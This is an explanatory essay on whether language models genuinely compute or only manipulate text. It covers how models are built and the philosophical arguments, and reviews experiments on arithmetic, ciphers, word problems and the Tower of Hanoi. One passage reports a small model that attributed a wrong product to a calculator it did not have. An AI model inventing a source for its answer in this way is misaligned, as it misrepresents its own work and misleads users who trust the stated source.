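# Text manipulation or computation: what language models do and whether their answers can be reliable

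## What is the difference between a language model and a conventional program?

A language model is a trained system that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on very large language models. People use them to draft letters and summarise reports, and also for work once done by conventional software or mathematicians, such as doing sums, writing code and finding proofs.

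A conventional program is a list of instructions that a programmer wrote. If a payroll program deducts the wrong tax, somebody can find the line that causes the error. A language model produces its answers using billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which took their values during training on text. Nobody wrote the steps it follows to get from a question to an answer. Some people conclude that a language model only shuffles words by statistics, and others that it is a new way of computing.

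### How a language model produces text

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The usual way to choose the tokens is byte-pair encoding, which repeatedly replaces the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols with a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) uses the string abcababc as an example. The most common pair is ab, so replacing it with d gives dcddc. Replacing dc with e then gives ede. On a large body of English, the same procedure produces a vocabulary on the order of ten thousand tokens, and most common words become single tokens.

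Language models differ in how they split numbers into tokens. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models split every number into single digits, while newer versions of Meta's Llama have a separate token for each number of up to three digits. So 408 is three tokens in Qwen and one in the newer Llama models.

The network then turns each token into a list of numbers. Schüle (2024) points out in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that tokens are from then on points in a space with many dimensions, rather than symbols. The network uses its weights to multiply and add these numbers, mixing in information from the other tokens, and produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "To be or not to", the token "be" should get a high probability.

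That gives one token. To get a whole answer, the software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, a process called decoding. The probability of the whole answer follows from the chain rule of probability theory. If q is the question and the answer is 408 in single digits, then

P(4, 0, 8 | q) = P(4 | q) × P(0 | q, 4) × P(8 | q, 4, 0)

Each factor is the probability of one digit given the question and the digits already written. If the three factors were 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the model would give 408 a probability of about 0.68. The probability of stopping there is a fourth factor, for the token that marks the end. The chain rule is exact, so any error comes from the factors, which are the model's learned estimates.

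A setting called temperature controls how random each choice of token is. In effect, the software raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 sharpens these to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and a temperature of 2 flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches zero, the software always chooses the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Baptista and colleagues note that greedy decoding can miss the most probable complete answer, because it never revises an earlier choice and a slightly less likely first token may lead to a much likelier continuation.

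The weights start out random. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts them so that the model gives more probability to whichever token came next in a huge collection of text (about 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3). The penalty for each token is minus the natural logarithm of its probability, so it is 0.69 for a token that the model rated at 0.5 and 4.6 for one that it rated at 0.01. The pretrained model is good at continuing text but not yet much use as an assistant. Millière and Buckner (2026) observe in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that it does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. Post-training fixes this by training the model further on example questions and answers and on human rankings of its responses.

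Post-training also teaches the most advanced models to write out intermediate steps before the answer. This text is called a chain of thought, and later steps can use it because every token goes back in as input. Writing out the steps can greatly improve accuracy. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes models that learned multiplication from strings of characters, some showing the full schoolbook working and the rest only the answer. When only a tenth or a quarter of the strings showed the working, the pretrained models got almost nothing right under greedy decoding. Reinforcement learning, in which a model generates answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward, then raised accuracy to 100%.

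### Computing by rules

The older idea of computing is based on how people calculate by hand. In the 1930s a "computer" was a clerk who did calculations. The mathematician Alan Turing (1936) argued that the clerk's next step depends only on the symbols in view and his "state of mind", that a finite number of each is enough, and that a machine can therefore do the same work. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) describes the clerk as having as much paper as he needs and a book of rules that he may not depart from in any detail. Programming a machine means writing the rule book as a table of instructions.

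A conventional program does symbolic computing, which means it applies explicit rules to discrete symbols according to their form. For example, the rule for carrying a 1 when adding is the same whether the numbers represent sheep or dollars.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence, built a theory of intelligence on this idea and presented it in their Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (Newell and Simon, 1975), which appeared in print in 1976. They define a physical symbol system as one that contains symbols (physical patterns), expressions that combine the symbols, and processes that create, change, copy and destroy expressions. An expression can stand for an object, which means the system can use the expression to affect the object or to act in ways that depend on it. An expression can also stand for a process that the system can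 carry out.

Newell and Simon hypothesised that a physical symbol system has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". "Sufficient" means that any large enough symbol system can be organised to be intelligent. "Necessary" means that anything with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a symbol system. They put this forward as an empirical claim that could be false. Language models challenge the "necessary" half, because if one ever counts as generally intelligent, either its weights contain symbols or the hypothesis is wrong.

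### 17 × 24, done both ways

The schoolbook method for 17 × 24 multiplies 17 by each digit of 24, starting from the right. For the first row, 4 × 7 is 28, which gives 8 and carries 2. Then 4 × 1 plus the carried 2 is 6, so the row is 68. For the second row, 2 × 7 is 14, which gives 4 and carries 1. Then 2 × 1 plus the carried 1 is 3, which makes 34. The 2 stands for 20, so 34 moves one place to the left and the row is 340. Adding 68 and 340 gives 8 in the units. The tens give 6 + 4 = 10, which leaves 0 and carries 1, and the hundreds give 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

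In a program that works this way, the programmer has fixed the table of single-digit products, the carrying rule, and the order of the steps in advance. The machine learned nothing from examples, and chance plays no part. The program contains nothing specific to 17 or 24, and the same few rules will multiply fifty-digit numbers.

Given the text "17 × 24 =", a Qwen model has to write the 4 of 408 first, whereas the schoolbook method starts with the last digit. This is hard because the hundreds column of 68 + 340 holds only a 3, so the 4 depends on a carry from the tens column, whose digit the model has not written yet. A Llama model has to settle all three digits in a single pass through the network, which is possible at least for simple sums. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Llama 3 8B correctly answered all of a thousand three-digit additions with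 no carries, writing each answer as a single token.

A language model's developers choose its token vocabulary, network design, training objective and decoding rule. Training sets the weights, and therefore everything that connects "17 × 24 =" with "408". Chance affects training through the random starting weights, and it also affects decoding if the temperature is above zero.

In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested several small models on all 8,100 products of two two-digit numbers, using a bare prompt and greedy decoding. Qwen3.5-2B was right on 66.6% of products of numbers with at most two digits. That model is tiny by current standards, and commercial models are better at arithmetic and often use a separate tool for larger calculations.

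A model can also write out its working and use the text so far roughly as Turing's clerk uses paper. Once 68 and 340 are in the text, it only has to add them. But it still produces each line by prediction, and can get a line wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) includes a case where Qwen3-8B sets out 62 × 79 as a textbook would and gets both partial products right (558 and 4340), but adds them up to get 4858 instead of 4898. After further training, the model got the answer right.

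It would be natural to blame chance for slips like this, and to expect them to vanish at temperature zero. They don't. At temperature zero the small Qwen model that Baptista and colleagues used wrote correct partial products for 473 × 45 and then added them to 21385, where the right answer is 21285. For 378 × 64 it gave 24072 at temperature zero, also wrong. At temperature 0.5 it reached the correct 24192 in four runs out of five. Five runs are far too few for a general claim about temperature, but they are enough to show that a model with no randomness can be wrong every time and one with some randomness can be right most of the time. One of the failed runs at 0.5 gave 24048 and attributed the figure to a calculator, which the model did not have. (The field's word for a plausible falsehood like that is hallucination.)

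### The exact program underneath

A language model is still a computer program in the ordinary sense. In February 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a file of 200 lines of plain Python that trains a small language model and generates text with it. He writes in *microgpt* that the file holds the full algorithm and that "everything else is just efficiency". According to *microgpt demystifying llms*, the program needs three standard modules, for files, mathematics and random numbers. Turing's clerk could run it by hand in a few lifetimes, throwing a die whenever the program needs a random number. Turing himself described a machine that uses chance in this way, which he called a digital computer "with a random element".

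At the level of weights and sums, a language model is symbolic computing. The machine can carry out billions of multiplications as specified and still write that 473 × 45 is 21385, when the correct product is 21285. Similarly, a weather program does its arithmetic correctly but sometimes forecasts sun on a day when it rains.

The dispute is therefore about whether, at a higher level of description, the steps between "17 × 24 =" and "408" amount to multiplying. At that level, the model's method does not guarantee a correct answer. Baptista and colleagues say that a model may be unlikely to state that 2 × 2 = 5, but there is "no hard constraint to prevent it". A calculator has such a constraint in its circuits.

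Finding out what a language model does requires examining the trained model. Concluding that a model only predicts tokens because it was trained to predict them is what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. This inference ignores post-training and mistakes the objective that shaped the system for a full description of what it does. The fact that the model runs on a computer doesn't show that it computes the answer either, as the weather program demonstrates.

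### Three questions that people run together

People arguing about language models often switch between asking whether the models compute, whether they solve problems, and whether their answers are reliable, although a yes to one of these questions settles little about the others. A printed table of all 8,100 two-digit products is perfectly reliable but computes nothing. A schoolchild who works through a page of long multiplication and occasionally forgets a carry is certainly computing, and most people would say solving problems too, but the teacher still has to check the answers.

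A language model clearly computes in the sense that its network does arithmetic. Whether it also computes the multiplication in a prompt depends on what counts as computing. Solving a problem is usually more demanding. It requires a method that gets the answer because of the problem's structure and would work on other problems of the same kind. Reliability can be measured by counting right answers under stated conditions, without taking a view on what happens inside the model. Bolton and colleagues measured reliability at 66.6%, which on its own is consistent with either a model that multiplies badly or one that does not multiply at all.

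Critics argue that a language model continues text in a likely way, and that its answer is right when the likely continuation happens to be true. In their view, a calculator given 17 × 24 shows 408 because it follows the rules of multiplication, while a language model writes 408 because that number is likely to come after the question. They conclude that the model manipulates text about problems without solving them.

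People who see language models as a new form of computing answer that training can build working procedures inside the network, whatever objective it uses. In their view, a user can run those procedures by describing a task in ordinary language, so the prompt is a program and the model is the machine that runs it. They accept that the model makes mistakes a calculator never would, but still consider it a computer.

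## Why do critics say language models manipulate text and do not solve problems?

Critics give several arguments for the claim that a language model only manipulates text. Some are based on how developers train the model, some on the gap between words and the things they stand for, and some on a comparison with older software such as theorem provers. These arguments are independent, so a critic could be right that a model does not know what a hamburger is and still be wrong that it cannot multiply.

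### The argument from training

The shortest argument goes like this:

1. Training rewards a language model only for predicting the next token.
2. A system does only what its training rewarded.
3. Therefore a language model only predicts tokens.

The second premise is the weak point, and Millière and Buckner call this step the redescription fallacy. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) challenges it by asking where this kind of reduction should stop. One could go a level lower and say that a language model doesn't "really" predict words either, but only does sums on arrays of numbers. Nobody is tempted to stop at that description, because training adjusted those numbers to predict words. But developers then adjust the numbers again so that the model answers questions and gives advice, so by the same reasoning it does those things too.

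Grzankowski and colleagues compare Play-Doh with WD-40. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner, but when children started playing with it, the manufacturer added colours and moulds and turned it into a toy. WD-40 was a formula for displacing water from machine parts. Many people use it as a lubricant, but the company seems never to have changed the base product for that purpose, so Grzankowski and colleagues say it is still just a water displacer. Post-training puts language models in the same class as Play-Doh because it redesigns them for a new purpose, though they may still serve that purpose badly.

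They also argue that "it predicts tokens" explains too little. Suppose one model can answer questions about who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s but not about how to whisk an egg, while another gives excellent baking advice but can't answer questions about baseball. Both predict tokens, so to explain the difference we have to describe what each has learned.

In arithmetic too, the training objective determines how an output scores but not how the network produces it. A network could get a good score on "17 × 24 =" by storing the answer, by estimating the size of the product and working out the last digit separately, or by multiplying. Stored answers don't help with products that never appeared in the training text. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) cites an earlier proof that next-token predictors can approximate any function that a Turing machine, an abstract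 model of a computer, can compute efficiently. So the next-token format doesn't rule out multiplication.

The paper's theorem is about recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. It concerns a "distinguisher", an algorithm that uses the next few tokens to tell the model's text from real text. According to the theorem, minimising the next-token penalty is enough to drive down the distinguisher's advantage, even though no distinguisher takes part in the training. A program that multiplies two numbers and compares the result with the product in the text is a distinguisher. If the products in the training text are correct, this program could easily spot a model that often got them wrong. Training that went far enough would therefore have to remove the errors, but real training can stop well short of that. Where the training text contains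 mistakes, the best predictor reproduces them.

### The question put to the model

Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London makes a more careful version of the argument in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). When a user types "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and the model answers "Neil Armstrong", Shanahan argues that the user is, in an important sense, asking which words are most likely to come next, given the statistics of public text, and not who walked on the Moon. The model also completes "After the ring was destroyed, Frodo Baggins returned to" with "the Shire", and "Twinkle twinkle" with "little star". The first answer is a fact about the world, the second is a fact about a novel, and the third is hardly a fact at all, but the prediction task is the same each time.

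Shanahan concludes that a "bare-bones" model, meaning the network and its weights without any surrounding software, doesn't really know anything. Knowing that "Burundi" is likely to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. Similarly, someone can know that "little" usually follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but the phrase "Twinkle, twinkle, little" doesn't state a fact that they could know.

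This correctly describes what the bare model outputs, but a person can ask two questions at once. Someone who enters 17 × 24 on a calculator is asking both which segments of the display will light up and what the product is, and the calculator's designers made sure that the two questions have the same answer. With a language model the two answers can differ, because when a misconception is popular, the most likely continuation repeats it. For arithmetic they mostly agree, because most people who publish a product have got it right. When nobody has published the product, the model has no frequency to look up and needs another way to find the likely digits, such as multiplying.

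Shanahan accepts much of this. He says a model does not cut and paste fragments of its training text, and that it can solve reasoning problems it has never seen, though unreliably. The most likely continuation of a clearly worded problem is an attempt to solve it. Given examples such as "brink, brank -> brunk", a model will continue "crick, crack" with "cruck".

Shanahan thinks post-training only slightly changes the question a model is given. For example, half the country might love an imaginary politician, Boris Frump, and half might detest him. Before post-training, the model might complete "Boris Frump is a" with either a compliment or an obscenity. After post-training, the question is which words are likely to come next that human raters would also approve of, and the answer is something like "well-known politician".

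Some mathematics supports Shanahan on this point. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* analyses a task in which a model multiplies a string of +1s and −1s, sometimes showing its working and sometimes giving only the answer. The paper shows that the first round of reinforcement learning is mathematically the same as next-token prediction on a mixture of texts with a different proportion of worked answers. So it is too simple to reply that post-training replaces prediction with something else.

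But rewarding a model for correct answers changes what it predicts. It then predicts which words are likely to come next in text that gets the answer right. For "17 × 24 =", that task is hardly different from finding 17 × 24.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies saying that language models are "just" predictors and could never have beliefs, as readers often took him to mean. He had written that many tasks requiring intelligence can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and now says he should have written "cast as". He is concerned with when words like "belief" are appropriate, and he thinks they become more so as developers add to the bare model: first the loop that turns it into a chatbot, then images as input, then actions such as fetching web pages and running code, and finally a robot body. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) makes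 a similar point about tools. Once a model works in a loop where its tokens trigger actions and the results come back as input, it chooses actions by predicting tokens, so the system has changed even though the predictor hasn't.

### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding is much older than language models. Roger Schank's group at Yale had written a program that answered questions about simple stories. Given a story in which a man in a restaurant was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger. Some researchers said the program understood the story. The philosopher John Searle replied with a thought experiment in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980).

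Searle imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, of which he cannot read a word, and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese characters to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the characters only by their shapes. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the reasoning in three steps. ("Strong AI" is Searle's name for the view that a suitably programmed computer literally understands.)

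1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese that gives an understanding of Chinese to any system that runs it.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore strong AI is false.

A common objection is that Searle is only one component of the room, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

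A subtler objection is that the running program might create a mind distinct from Searle's. The philosopher David Cole suggests asking the room, in Chinese, how tall it is and what it had for breakfast. The answers would not be Searle's and would not draw on his beliefs or memories. If anyone in the room understands Chinese, it is someone else, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence either way. I don't think Searle has a good answer to this objection, although it gives no evidence that anyone in the room does understand.

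Searle's Chinese room argument applies to every computer program. Schank's program, which he discussed, was conventional symbolic computing, and he was also arguing against Newell and Simon. He says that a computer asked for 2 plus 2 will print 4 without any idea that "4" means 4, and that his car and his adding machine understand "exactly nothing". But he also says that the adding machine "has calculating capacities, but no intentionality", where intentionality means being about something. So Searle thinks a machine can calculate without understanding. His argument therefore doesn't support critics who say that a calculator solves 17 × 24 but a language model does not.

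Searle adds that simulating a thing does not produce it, since nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave them drenched. This argument is less persuasive for arithmetic than for rain, because a machine that correctly simulates every step of a long multiplication also produces the answer.

### The octopus and the parrot

Bender and Koller, both computational linguists, adapted this line of thought to systems that learn from text. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation M ⊆ E × I. That is, M is a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that people can use it to convey. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. Intents concern things outside language, such as a window that somebody wants open. They can also concern abstract things, such as a bank account. The argument is then:

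1. Meaning relates expressions to something outside language.
2. A language model's training data consists only of expressions.
3. A learner that sees only one side of a relation cannot learn the relation.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller illustrate this criticism with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and chat by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics. Eventually it cuts the cable and replies to A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus cannot build one because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, but it gets by with replying, "Cool idea, great job!" Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and begs for advice, and the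 octopus cannot give any. When Bender and Koller tried a similar plea on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!"

Their other example is closer to problem solving. They imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without inputs, outputs or a compiler, and then asking it to run a program. They call the test "ridiculous" because the code alone does not include information on how to execute it.

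The working code that people now produce with language models doesn't refute Bender and Koller's argument, because they define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. They concede that the code on GitHub contains unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, and that a learner able to interpret them would have "partial grounding". They also say that their argument does not apply to models trained further on tasks such as reading comprehension, where the data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. Post-training that rewards code for passing its tests departs even further from string prediction, so the argument covers pretrained models but doesn't settle the question for finished products.

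One of their supporting points is weak even for pretraining. They say that people always have new things to talk about, so an octopus that didn't grasp meaning would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. That might be right for conversation about coconuts and bears, but it isn't for arithmetic, because the schoolbook method of multiplication covers infinitely many products. An octopus that worked out the method from the telegraph traffic could answer multiplication problems that neither A nor B had ever sent.

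The phrase "stochastic parrot" comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and two co-authors, 2021), where "stochastic" means governed by chance. The paper is mainly about the risks of ever larger models, including people's tendency to find meaning in synthetic text where there is none. A stochastic parrot produces text by "stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data according to how they tend to combine, without reference to meaning. Grzankowski and colleagues point out that this differs from the claim that models only predict the next word, because a predictor might in principle use meaning, and actual parrots mimic sounds without predicting anything.

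Bender has since put the point more strongly. *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, a report in the student newspaper The Student Life on a lecture she gave in November 2024, quotes her as saying that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared the model to a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random stock answers. Taken literally, this is false. Someone who guessed the product of two two-digit numbers at random, choosing between the smallest possible answer (100) and the largest (9801), would be right about once in ten thousand tries. The small Qwen model that Bolton and colleagues tested was right about two times in three. A more charitable reading is that nothing in the process is directed at truth, which is a separate criticism about whether the answers can be trusted. That claim also needs an argument if the model's post-training rewarded correct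 answers.

Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the parrots paper, published a post in March 2026 titled *No, "AI" is not a Stochastic Parrot*. In it, she applies the phrase "stochastic parrot" only to language models, not to larger AI systems. So a chatbot that passes a sum to a calculator is not, as a whole, a stochastic parrot in her sense.

Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the term "AI", saying it has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. She describes systems for folding proteins, playing Go, translating and producing text as separate and purpose-built, even if they share components. This is right about protein folding and Go but much less convincing about translating, summarising and solving logic puzzles, which a single language model can do, as Shanahan noted in 2022. Bender also describes statistical systems in general as extracting patterns from training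 data and using them to produce outputs for new inputs. On that description, the outputs can go beyond anything in the data, and a system might extract a multiplication rule as one of its patterns.

### Solutions and predictions

Some critics focus less on meaning than on how language models differ from symbolic systems. They say a symbolic system returns a solution because its steps follow the structure of the problem, while a language model returns a prediction of what a solution would look like.

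Language models also differ from older chatbots in how easily users can tell what the system can do. *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024), the slides for the same lecture, describes how developers used to build chatbots by listing the things a user might want and mapping each one to a specific action. Such systems were brittle and slow to extend, but users could tell fairly well what they did. A language model replies to anything, including requests it cannot carry out.

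Shanahan says we can trust a theorem prover because it runs on a process whose "causal structure mirrors the truth-preserving inferential structure of the problem". Each step in the machine corresponds to a valid step in the logic. A language model that writes out an argument, by contrast, is imitating well-formed arguments from its training text or its prompt, and nothing guarantees that the imitation preserves truth.

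The lack of a guarantee is a real difference, but a prediction can still be a solution. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse, for example, has solved a problem in mechanics. "Prediction" describes what an output estimates, while "solution" means that the output answers the problem and, in the stricter sense, that a suitable method produced it. Symbolic programs don't always return solutions either. If a programmer gives a payroll program the wrong tax rule, the program will follow it exactly and miscalculate the tax every month.

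Shanahan leaves open the possibility that a language model could work like a theorem prover. He says that to trust a model's reasoning fully, someone would have to examine its internal workings and find a mechanism that is faithful to logic in the way a theorem prover is. His contrast between the two is therefore an empirical claim about what is inside trained models, and describing how they were trained cannot settle it.

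He also points out that logic is neutral about content, which weakens the arguments from meaning. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and we can work this out without knowing what a squirgle is. Similarly, if Searle were in a room with a rule book for logic, he could draw valid conclusions about subjects he had never heard of. So a lack of contact with the world is no objection to saying that a model reasons, although it may be a serious objection to saying that it believes.

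Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues (2025) argue in *Large language models are not about natural language* that human language depends on a recursive procedure, which applies again to its own results and so builds phrases inside phrases. The resulting structures determine what a sentence means. Language models are instead probabilistic models of "flattened" strings of words. Bolhuis and colleagues see little new in this approach, since the mathematician Andrei Markov published a statistical analysis of the vowels and consonants in Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* in 1913.

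The comparison with Markov understates what the models do. Grzankowski and colleagues explain that the simplest predictor uses only the previous token, whereas a modern language model uses many earlier tokens and the relations between them. We can also infer little about a model's internal processing from the fact that its input and output are flat strings, since a calculator takes in "17 × 24" as a flat string and still computes the answer. Even Bender and Koller cite research that found something like grammatical structure in the word representations of earlier models.

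Bolhuis and colleagues also argue from "impossible" languages, whose rules depend on word order in a way that no human language's do. They say children cannot acquire such patterns, and they cite studies in which language models did not distinguish normal English from English written backwards. Other researchers dispute this, citing an experiment in which models learned English better than impossible variants of it. Bolhuis and colleagues answer that the worst result there came from randomly shuffled words, which are not a language. If they are right, language models are poor theories of how children learn to speak, but that would not make them worse at solving problems. An ordinary computer can solve problems even though it can process English backwards as easily as forwards.

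### Meaning and reference

Critics have a stronger argument when they say that a language model's words do not refer to anything, or not in the way that ours do. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same comparison to explain why symbols must at some point connect to perception or to interaction with the world. Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, argues that an "ambiguity barrier" prevents models from tying their words to definite concepts. Replies about training objectives or hidden mechanisms do not answer this argument, because a mechanism for multiplying numbers does not connect the word "coconut" to actual coconuts.

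How much it matters depends on what meaning is. Grzankowski and colleagues suspect that the debate depends on whether one accepts distributional semantics, the theory that a word's meaning lies in the contexts where it occurs. Anyone who accepts it will think that text contains plenty of meaning to learn. Bender emphasizes intention. In WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us*, she responds to the claim that humans are stochastic parrots too by saying that we reuse other people's phrases because they are meaningful to us and because we want to communicate something. Startwords' *mapping latent spaces* objects, from the perspective of historical research, that scholars regularly find meaning in folktale motifs and nursery rhymes that never had a single author with a clear purpose. This shows that readers can find meaning nobody intended, but not that whatever produced the text meant anything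 by it.

Many of Searle's opponents agree with him that a computer shut in a room cannot know what a hamburger is, and propose giving it a body with cameras and arms so that it can find out. Shanahan points out that a person asked whether a pot of water is full can look and then change their answer, while a simple chatbot cannot. He thinks we ordinarily use words like "belief" in situations where this kind of checking is possible.

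Some problems therefore remain out of reach of a system that has only text, however well it calculates. If a model is told that a warehouse holds 17 crates of 24 eggs, it can answer that there are 408 eggs, as a calculator could, even if nothing connects its word "egg" to real eggs. But it cannot find out how many eggs are in the warehouse this morning unless someone counts them or it has a camera.

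## What do the models' failures and successes show?

One way to tell whether a system solves problems or matches patterns is to change the question slightly. A pupil who has learned long multiplication can work out 17 × 24, 18 × 23 or the number of eggs in 17 crates of 24, but a pupil who has only memorised a few answers can't. So if the new question poses the same problem, or another of the same kind, a solver's accuracy should stay the same and a pattern matcher's should fall.

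Critics of language models use this test to argue from failures, and defenders use it to argue from successes. Neither inference is reliable on its own. A pocket calculator with an eight-digit display can multiply, but it fails on 99,999 × 99,999 because the answer has ten digits. A pupil who gets a whole page of sums right may have copied the answers. The most useful experiments can distinguish an inability to compute from a limit like the calculator's, and computed answers from copied ones.

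### Ciphers and unlikely answers

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by Tom McCoy and colleagues, argues that because developers train language models to predict text, the models should do better when a task is common in text and when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if neither affects which answer is right. ("Autoregression" means predicting each item in a series from the items before it.) McCoy and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI's main models at the time.

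One task was to decode rot-13, a cipher that replaces each letter with the one 13 places further on, so that HELLO becomes URYYB. People on internet forums used it to hide spoilers, so training text contains plenty of examples. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a likely sequence of words, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one. The rule applies to each letter separately, whether or not the words make sense.

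GPT-4 was also much better at multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32 than at multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31. The two calculations are equally hard, but the first is common on the internet because it converts Celsius to Fahrenheit.

So GPT-4 was not simply running the rule. But it wasn't ignoring the rule either, and Bayes' theorem helps to show why:

P(text | cipher) ∝ P(cipher | text) × P(text)

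A decoder that applies rot-13 exactly sets P(cipher | text) to zero for every text except the right one, so it makes no difference how likely the text is. If the decoder is unsure of some letters, several texts remain possible, and P(text) makes the decoder favour the most ordinary one. People read bad handwriting the same way. We would expect noisy decoding to produce a gap like the one between 51% accuracy on likely messages and 13% on unlikely ones. A system that relied only on what people usually write would have got almost none of the unlikely messages right, because there are far too many to guess from.

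In 2024, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy extended this work by having models decode ciphers with every shift from 1 to 25, writing out their working letter by letter. If the models only remembered examples, they should do well at 13 and badly elsewhere. If they counted through the alphabet and sometimes made mistakes, accuracy should fall as the counting gets longer. Both patterns appeared. The models also did better when the correct answer was a more likely piece of text, and this alone could move GPT-4's accuracy between 26% and 70%. Prabhakar and colleagues concluded that the models were combining memory with a probabilistic version of genuine reasoning. This experiment is more informative than a failure alone because each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors.

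McCoy and colleagues also repeated their tests on OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better, especially on rare versions of common tasks, but it was still more accurate when the task or the answer was likely. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues also give the models credit, arguing that once we recognise language models as statistical predictors of words, "it becomes remarkable" that they can do rot-13 at all.

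### Word problems with a useless clause

A year later, in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple applied the same idea to school mathematics. Many developers measured their models on GSM8K, a public collection of word problems for schoolchildren that a model might have seen in training. The researchers turned 100 of these problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Changing the names had little effect on accuracy, but changing the numbers lowered it for every model they tested.

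Some of the variation in scores comes from sampling. If a model has a 90% chance of getting each question right, its score on a set of 100 questions has a standard error of three percentage points, so scores of 86% and 93% on two versions of the set are little evidence of a real difference. New numbers can also make a calculation harder. But chance should raise scores as often as it lowers them, so a drop across all the models suggests that some had seen the original questions or very similar ones.

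The more damaging test added a clause that sounds relevant but isn't. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and on Sunday twice as many as on Friday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but several models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. Clauses like this cut accuracy by up to 65%. Even o1-preview, an early version of o1, lost 17.5 percentage points, a drop far too large to be explained by sampling.

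Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data rather than reasoning formally. Children make a similar mistake, though. In 1979, researchers in Grenoble told primary-school pupils that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was. Most calculated an answer from the numbers, such as 36. The pupils knew how to add, but because school word problems rarely include unnecessary numbers, they had learned to use every number they were given.

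The comparison with children doesn't excuse the models' mistake. Most of the work in a word problem is choosing which operations to use, and a model subtracts the small kiwis because phrases like "but five of them" often go with subtraction. This mistake is therefore better evidence of pattern matching than the cipher results are, at least for the models of 2024. It doesn't show whether those models had no other method or used a shortcut when the question looked familiar.

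### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known experiment of this kind comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that they could make harder in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes on one of them. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

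A simple recursive method moves eight disks by moving the top seven to the spare peg, then the largest disk, and then the seven on top of it. The same method moves the seven, and so on down to one. A stack of N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. Someone who understands the method should find that ten disks take longer than five but are no more difficult.

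The models did well on small stacks and began to fail at seven or eight disks. Giving them the method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a limit on how well the models could carry out logical steps. The result also counts against the idea that the models failed because they hadn't found the method.

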